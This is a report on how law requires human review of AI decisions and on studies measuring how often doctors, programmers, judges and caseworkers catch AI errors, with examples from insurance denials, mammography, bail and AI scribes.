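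Because Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) illustrates this with a lung scan. An AI system gives a nodule an 87% probability of being malignant. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, but the radiologist can't explain because she has only a score and a heat map. Since she formally makes the diagnosis, the decision may not count as solely automated, and the patient may lose Article 22's right to information about the system's logic.

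This matters less if the radiologist examines the scan and forms her own view, because the patient then has someone who can defend the diagnosis. If she only signs off on the score, the patient may get neither a real review nor the protection of Article 22.

European authorities and courts have narrowed this gap. Data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank refusing a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 for such a score just by having an employee sign the refusal.

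The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when an insurer's own doctor signs off the output of the insurer's software. A patient arguing that the doctor's role was a formality would also need evidence of how the doctor worked, and three of the patients suing Cigna failed on this point.

### What California and Arizona require

The California health insurance provision at issue in the Cigna case bars any "individual" other than a licensed physician or health professional, competent in the clinical issue, from denying care as medically unnecessary. Because software isn't an individual, it was unclear whether the provision covered it. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, makes clear that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The licensed professional must also consider the patient's own history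 and circumstances. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance, but SB 1120 doesn't require a similar test of the professionals.

Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each claim or request for advance approval that the insurer wants to deny as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing fifty denials in ten seconds would break that rule, but the law sets no minimum review time, so a director who opened each file for ten seconds could still claim to have reviewed it.

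Both states require a professional for denials but let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense in insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. It would be a poor model for prescribing, where approving the wrong dose can harm the patient.

California's newest law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal at work. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) explains that bills signed that month take effect on January 1, 2027 unless they set another date. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely on it primarily, a person must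 review the decision and the worker gets a notice and access to data.

This structure avoids much of the paradox in Article 22 of the GDPR, where adding a human can end the worker's special protection. An employer that adds a human but still relies mainly on the system takes on further duties under SB 947. Having a person sign off isn't enough to avoid the law, though employers may now argue that they relied on the system only a little.

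SB 947 also requires evidence from outside the system. The California Legislature's analysis of the June 2026 version lists sources such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the system's output to punish a worker if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. For example, if software flags a delivery driver as unreliable, the reviewer would need evidence such as delivery records or a witness's account, rather than a second look at the same score.

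This is close to the information condition for a checkpoint, and it leaves a record that an outsider can inspect. It can still fail if a manager who already believes the score looks only for evidence that supports it, or if a supervisor's evaluation reflects the software's earlier scores.

| Law | Who reviews | Required qualification | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer, or two people for remote biometric identification | Training and authority, but no licence | The design must allow effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no catch rate |
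| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who intervenes on request in some automated decisions | None in the text, though guidelines expect authority and competence | None |
| California SB 1120 | A health professional, before a medical denial | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | Periodic review of the tool, not of the professional |
| California SB 947 | A human reviewer, if the employer relies primarily on the system | No professional licence | Corroborating evidence in each case, but no test of reviewers |
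| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, before a medical denial | A medical licence | None |

Regulators could ask for more under Article 14, because they can test whether people are able to oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) covers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would have confirmed that Cigna's doctors were licensed and had to sign each denial, but somebody would have had to test the doctors to learn whether they could recognise a wrong denial.

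## Do reviewers catch errors in controlled trials?

To test whether a doctor can recognise a wrong denial, someone has to show her denials already known to be wrong. Researchers have run experiments like this with AI-written code, messages to patients, diagnoses and evaluations of teaching, and reviewers usually missed more than half of the errors. But the studies counted different things, and some of the best-known figures are falls in accuracy, which don't show how many errors reviewers noticed.

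### Three steps to a catch

To stop an unsafe dose of rivaroxaban, a pharmacist has to look at evidence that could reveal the mistake, such as yesterday's creatinine, recognise what it means, and refuse or change the dose. Suppose she looks at the creatinine result for 80% of wrong doses and recognises the problem in 70% of those cases. She acts on 80% of the problems she recognises, because a senior physician talks her out of the rest. She then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448 of the wrong doses, or about 45%.

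At these invented rates, she fails to stop more than half of the wrong doses, even though no single rate looks alarming. If training fixed one step, so that she recognised every problem she looked at, she would still stop only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of them.

Researchers can measure this chain at different points. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs a reviewer identifies, which for this pharmacist is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The correction rate is the share she replaces with correct ones, which is at most 45% here because she might replace one wrong dose with another. Neither rate means much without a count of false alarms, because a pharmacist who challenged every dose would have a perfect catch rate.

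### Planting errors

A hospital can't calculate from its own records what share of wrong doses its reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Experimenters solve this problem by inserting a known number of errors into AI outputs and counting how many the reviewers find.

This design can't show how often an AI system errs, since the experimenters choose the number of errors. It also can't show how reviewers would handle the system's own mistakes, which may be subtler or more obvious than the planted ones. Participants know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than usual, but they also know that no patient will be harmed if they approve a mistake, which may make them less careful.

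### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied each step reviewers go through to catch an error. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each write six short functions using an AI coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the built-in tests in two, and had a silent defect in two. Code with a silent defect passed the tests but got a less obvious requirement or an unusual input wrong. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before moving on.

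Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests, but only about half of the cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 49% |
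| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted checking.

One task shows why looking was the weakest step. The function had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its work, and see nothing wrong. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the defect either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. So the participant had to suspect a problem with refunds before she could find it.

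Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high as when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to find bad reviews. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably identify bad reviews either. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

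After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant, and they interpreted the results better. This suggests that feedback can improve review, although participants may also have become more familiar with the tasks. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". A pharmacist on a ward doesn't get that kind of warning and may never find out which of the doses she approved were wrong.

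The 39% figure also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. Some participants admitted they tried less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

### Editing a message and leaving the error in

Physicians can do even worse on a task that is part of their normal work. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days, for a stomach bug. Only five of the 20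 physicians flagged this last error.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had evidently read at least part of the draft. At least 65% missed the error in each draft, but no more than 45% sent any given draft unedited. For each of the four drafts, at least four of the 20 physicians changed something and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would count those reviews as successes.

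Another reason the ketoacidosis reply was hard to correct is that its generic advice about stomach viruses could be sound for a child who had one. To see the danger, the physician had to diagnose the child from the parent's message rather than proofread the reply. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

### False alarms and unchanged scores

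In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often reviewers caught errors and how often they raised false alarms. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, judging them for a particular kind of learner. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned participants that EduPanel could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been deliberately altered by at least two points.

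The researchers kept an altered score only if a viewer could judge it from the video itself and the experts had a clear consensus on it. That left 26 planted errors. They counted an error as caught if an expert rated her agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5, so a neutral 3 was a miss.

By this measure, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of errors when the altered score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A four-point error turns the worst possible score into the best, or the reverse, and the experts still missed nearly half of these. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

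A wrong score for a video is less clear-cut than a wrong dose of rivaroxaban. The experts' own scores often differed, and the reference scores came from one researcher who had seen the AI's comments. But the screening removed errors that required outside knowledge to spot, and those may be the hardest to catch. In one biology video, for example, the narrator placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all twelve experts accepted the explanation in their unaided scoring, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

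Dong and colleagues also found that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. They revised their scores in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was correct. Leaving a score unchanged is often the right response, because an expert whose original score was right should keep it after noticing that the AI is wrong. Her inaction would do harm only if the AI's score became final unless she objected.

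### What a fall in accuracy measures

Other experiments compare people's answers after right and wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

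Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The lower figures are therefore also the shares of wrong suggestions that each group corrected.

Without an unaided comparison, the 37-point fall doesn't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because right suggestions may also have raised it. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time with no suggestion, right suggestions added about 12 points and wrong ones took away about 25. If they would have been right only 50% of the time, wrong suggestions took away less than five points.

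The same problem affects attempts to count automation bias directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help people recognise bad AI advice. According to OR Manager's *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, both with and without help from an AI model. Half also saw an explanation of the model's decision based on the patient's images. Accuracy rose by 4.4% with a sound model and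 explanations, but fell with models the researchers had deliberately biased.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but didn't help clinicians recover from the fall in accuracy. The evidence of bias was on the screen, but clinicians seem not to have recognized it. A clinician may know that weak bones don't cause respiratory failure and still not conclude that a model relying on bone density is unreliable.

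### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI makes physicians less vulnerable to errors. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

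Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources, but didn't have to. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for 22 physicians and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A participant who followed a false lead to the wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn many of the points.

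The physicians given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If they cover all six patients, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some may not have seen the errors.

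Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, and that wrong advice from a human colleague would have the same effect. The trial can't rule this out because no group received the same wrong advice from a person. Researchers could test the objection by giving two groups identical recommendations, attributed to ChatGPT in one group and to a consultant in the other.

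If Zwaan and colleagues are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened, and warnings specifically about AI may do little to prevent it. The finding would still matter for checkpoints, because these physicians often failed to stop wrong recommendations, and a hospital that relies on a physician as a check needs her to stop them whatever their source.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show that the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. If physicians would have scored 73% without ChatGPT, the flawed advice didn't lower their scores overall. The trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped without fully protecting anyone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians.

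### How much expertise helps

Subject expertise seems to help reviewers correct errors more than experience with the tool does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. But correction rates also rose with experience in the mammography experiment, from 20% for inexperienced radiologists to 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

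*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a small 2025 experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). They read every scan once with AI markings and once without. In half of the scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with the false markings. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

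One explanation is that experts form their own view, which they can compare with the AI's. A novice who can't tell whether a dark spot is an aneurysm has little basis for rejecting a confident marking. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were less confident in their own ratings and more likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a higher category.

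These results support requiring reviewers to be able to make the decision unaided, but they don't show that this ability is enough. Although the most experienced radiologists did better than the novices, they still gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so they would have been an unreliable final check.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

All of these experiments had far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate in a live system. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, and Qazi and colleagues put them in half of the recommendations that one group saw. By contrast, physicians testing ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch judged 0.4% of responses unsafe or inaccurate.

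Experimenters use so many errors for a practical reason. To see 26 errors from a system that is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 2,600 outputs, and most would give up long before the end. Studies of cancer screening face the same difficulty. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to measure how a high share of cancers affects radiologists. Half the women in their set of mammograms had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

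Research on visual search suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In laboratory experiments, people look through cluttered pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. They miss a larger share of the targets when few of the pictures contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and give two main reasons for it. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before they report one.

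A simple model shows how demanding stronger evidence can lead to missed errors even if the reviewer stays attentive. Suppose the pharmacist could put a number on how suspicious each dose seems to her. Right doses average 0 and wrong doses average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and she challenges any dose above a certain threshold. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is:

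1 + ln(right doses ÷ wrong doses) ÷ 2

If half of the doses are wrong, the best threshold is 1, and she misses 16% of the wrong doses. If 1% are wrong, the best threshold rises to about 3.3, and she misses about 90% of the wrong doses, even though she can tell right doses from wrong ones as well as before. With the threshold still at 1, she would challenge about 19 right doses for every wrong one she stopped, and after a few weeks she would probably start to accept the system's dose when she was unsure.

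Minimising the total number of mistakes is the wrong aim if a missed error can kill a patient and a false alarm leads only to a phone call. If she treated a missed error as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the rarer errors would return to 1, but she and the ward would have to put up with the calls from false alarms.

The programmers' results suggest that people may relax quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Biro and colleagues likewise suspected that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

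If an AI system errs once in a hundred cases, its reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in these experiments did. Reviewers have more reason to check carefully when their decisions affect real patients, which could partly offset this.

The table below lists catches and corrections separately from changes in accuracy, because a 14-point fall in accuracy doesn't mean that reviewers missed 14% of the errors.

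| Study | Reviewers | Task | Wrong outputs shown | Errors caught or corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew some Python | Complete short programs with a coding agent | 4 of 6, including 2 silent defects | 39% of silent defects corrected | Not measured |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Edit AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 | About 33% corrected | Not measured |
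| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | Check AI scores for teaching videos | 26 valid planted errors among 120 scores | 44% caught, with 10% false alarms | Not measured for planted errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Rate mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 correct suggestions | 20–46% corrected, depending on experience | 37–60 points lower than with right suggestions |
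| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Diagnose respiratory failure | Predictions from deliberately biased models | Not measured | Lower with biased models, and explanations did not restore it |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians with AI training | Diagnose fictional patients | 3 of 6 in one group, no planted errors in the other | Not measured | 14 points lower than with unmodified advice |

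## What reviewers do at work

A hospital that uses the dosing system on its wards has a log of what the system proposed and what the pharmacist did, but no planted errors to count. A manager can use the log to calculate the pharmacist's override rate, the share of proposals she refused or changed. A low rate may mean that the system is nearly always right or that the pharmacist has stopped checking the proposals.

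### Overrides and catches

Suppose that pharmacists at two hospitals each review 1,000 proposed doses and override 20 of them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong doses overridden | 8 | 15 |
| Right doses overridden | 12 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 15% |
| Wrong doses approved | 2 | 85 |

The override rates are identical, but the pharmacist at Hospital B approves 85 wrong doses and the one at Hospital A approves two. If reviewers act on every error they identify, the general relationship is:

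override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

The manager can get only the left-hand side of the equation from the log. To work out the catch rate, he also needs to know how often the system is wrong and how often the pharmacist objects to a correct dose.

Following the patients afterwards only partly solves the problem, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under the other decision. If the pharmacist withholds rivaroxaban and the patient does well, that patient might have done equally well on 15 mg.

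Workplace data can measure attention (whether the reviewer looked at the evidence), agreement (whether she agreed with the AI) or accuracy (whether the decision was right). Agreement is the easiest to measure because software records it automatically. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches would have agreed with PxDx almost every time.

### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

Sometimes an accident reveals which recommendations were wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The staff decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The score uses county records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home or someone will report the family again. If the score for predicted risk of removal was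 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

Some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of families' real histories. The county disclosed the fault, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers often resisted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations largely supported the workers' decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

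The workers had information that the faulty score left out. They had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in county records. Many had learned the job before the score existed. An alarming call or a long history of earlier reports was reason enough to investigate, so they didn't need to discover the software fault.

The workers did take the tool into account. In a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that after the county introduced the tool, workers screened in 77% of the reports with the highest predicted risk of removal, up from 65%. For other reports, the rate fell from 61% to 49%.

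According to the longer paper, the fault didn't occur at random, so the families it affected may have differed from others in ways that workers could notice. With the true score and type of allegation held constant, the odds of being screened in were about 1.7 times as high for reports whose displayed score was too low as for correctly scored ones. A lower displayed score is unlikely to have made workers more worried, so these reports were probably more serious than even their true scores suggested.

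The evidence is weaker for reports that the system wrongly flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to screen out. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in 57% of these, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. But the later paper counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports. Workers seemed to screen in the flagged ones more often, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family, although neither difference met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. So workers may have resisted wrong flags more than right ones but still followed them too often. Having to ask a supervisor makes it harder for workers to disagree with a flag, even when they have good reason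 to.

The study comes closer to measuring accuracy than an override log does, because it compares workers' decisions with corrected scores and with what social workers later decided. It still doesn't give a catch rate. Nobody investigated the reports that workers screened out, so nobody knows how many children in danger were among them.

Human review also affected who was investigated. After the county began using the tool, workers screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of 9 points. If the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring reports at the same overall rate, the gap would have been 15 points. These figures don't show which decisions were more accurate, but measuring only how often workers agreed with the score would not have revealed the difference.

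### Judges who override risk scores

Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial did much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

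To judge these overrides, the researchers needed to know what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among their defendants is close to the rate for all defendants, including those stricter judges would have detained.

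Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share of defendants that judge released. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. By repeating this for defendants below each risk-score cutoff, they estimated how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate prevented judges from looking more accurate just because they were stricter.

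About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

The court's overall figures show how a judge could do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of these missed court or were arrested again. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, the rate for the detained 17% would have been:

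(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9%

On these figures, the judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. The 9% is very imprecise, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

The study found little evidence that judges were pursuing goals other than low misconduct, such as fairness or preventing violence. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, counted only violent ones or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, so the others did not appear to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

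### The judges who did better

About 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so a court administrator couldn't have found them from an override log. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted who they were. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but the researchers found no clear explanation.

Judges who performed better in the earlier half of their cases also tended to perform better in the later half, so their results weren't just luck. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise.

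Better and weaker judges used the information the algorithm had similarly. They differed in how they used facts it didn't have, such as a defendant's address or mental health. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted. Weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

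In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay. Better judges were also much more likely to release people on conditions such as counselling or drug treatment. Extra information helped when it was relevant to the defendant's risk and the judge could tell it was.

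The labels make these comparisons look more clear-cut than they are. Most scores were too noisy to classify the judges with confidence, so the researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability of underperforming the algorithm was below 90%. Even a judge with an estimated 80% chance of being worse than the algorithm would have been in that group.

The call workers may have done better partly because they knew more about their cases. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A pharmacist who approves doses from a summary screen is like the judges, while one who can open the chart and speak to the patient is more like a call worker.

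The two studies also gave reviewers different tasks. Call workers had to resist scores that a software fault had made wrong, and they could find the correct history by searching the records. Judges had to improve on a score that was working as designed. The hotline study doesn't show that call workers would have improved on a correctly calculated score. Workers who are good at spotting faulty scores could still make decisions worse by overriding sound ones. Both tools were also simple statistical models that produced a number, and reviewers may find it harder to resist a language model's proposal when it comes with supporting arguments.

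### Editing AI-written notes

Many doctors now review clinical notes drafted by AI scribes that listen to patient visits. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns that doctors are accepting too much of this text unchanged. He cites a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left nearly one note in seven unedited.

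*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data unchanged. Separately, the physicians rated 356 drafts for errors and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never proposed.

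Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 unedited notes could have been fine. About eight of the 143 would have contained a serious error if such errors were as common there as in the rated drafts, but none would have if physicians had corrected every serious error they came across. Taylor and colleagues don't report which drafts were both wrong and unedited, so the data can't show how many unedited notes contained serious errors.

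The share of words changed is also a poor measure of how much a correction matters. Fixing a dose in a 200-word note may change one word, or 0.5% of the text, while rewriting a harmless paragraph changes far more. Physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and some of that variation probably reflects taste and specialty. The share of words changed measures agreement with the draft's wording, and only indirectly measures attention.

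When clinicians do edit, they mostly change clinical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medication. Changes to style were much rarer. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. These clinicians were clearly reading for meaning, but the sample included only notes with edits, and the researchers didn't count the errors that clinicians left uncorrected.

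Doctors may find it easier to add missing facts than to remove false ones. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewing 248 notes added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero, and in total they added about eight times as many words as they deleted. Mostly adding text could be a good response to a scribe that omits things, and omissions were also the most common fault in the UC Davis drafts. But physicians there found invented information in 11.5% of drafts, and correcting that usually means deleting or replacing text.

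*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of AI-written summaries for 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI versions. Light editing was therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy. The senior doctors also rated the AI drafts as more complete.

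Human review can still remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not carry over to AI scribes, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas an invented diagnosis can read naturally. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to notice what is missing.

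### Citations to cases that don't exist

Court filings are easier to check, because anybody with access to a legal database can look up a citation. In Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury case against an airline, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting brief, which cited several court decisions that didn't exist. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and in 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

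The lawyer who signed was qualified, had time to check and could have refused to file the brief. He would have found the problem by looking up the cases, but he relied on his colleague and didn't read them. In the terms used for the controlled trials, the review failed at the first step, before his legal knowledge could make a difference.

A count of such filings measures failures of accuracy, and each one is a definite miss. It doesn't show what share of fake citations lawyers catch, because a lawyer who finds one and deletes it leaves no public record. If the count rises, lawyers may be checking less carefully, but they may also be using AI more, or judges and opponents may be getting better at finding fakes.

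### Developers and their agents

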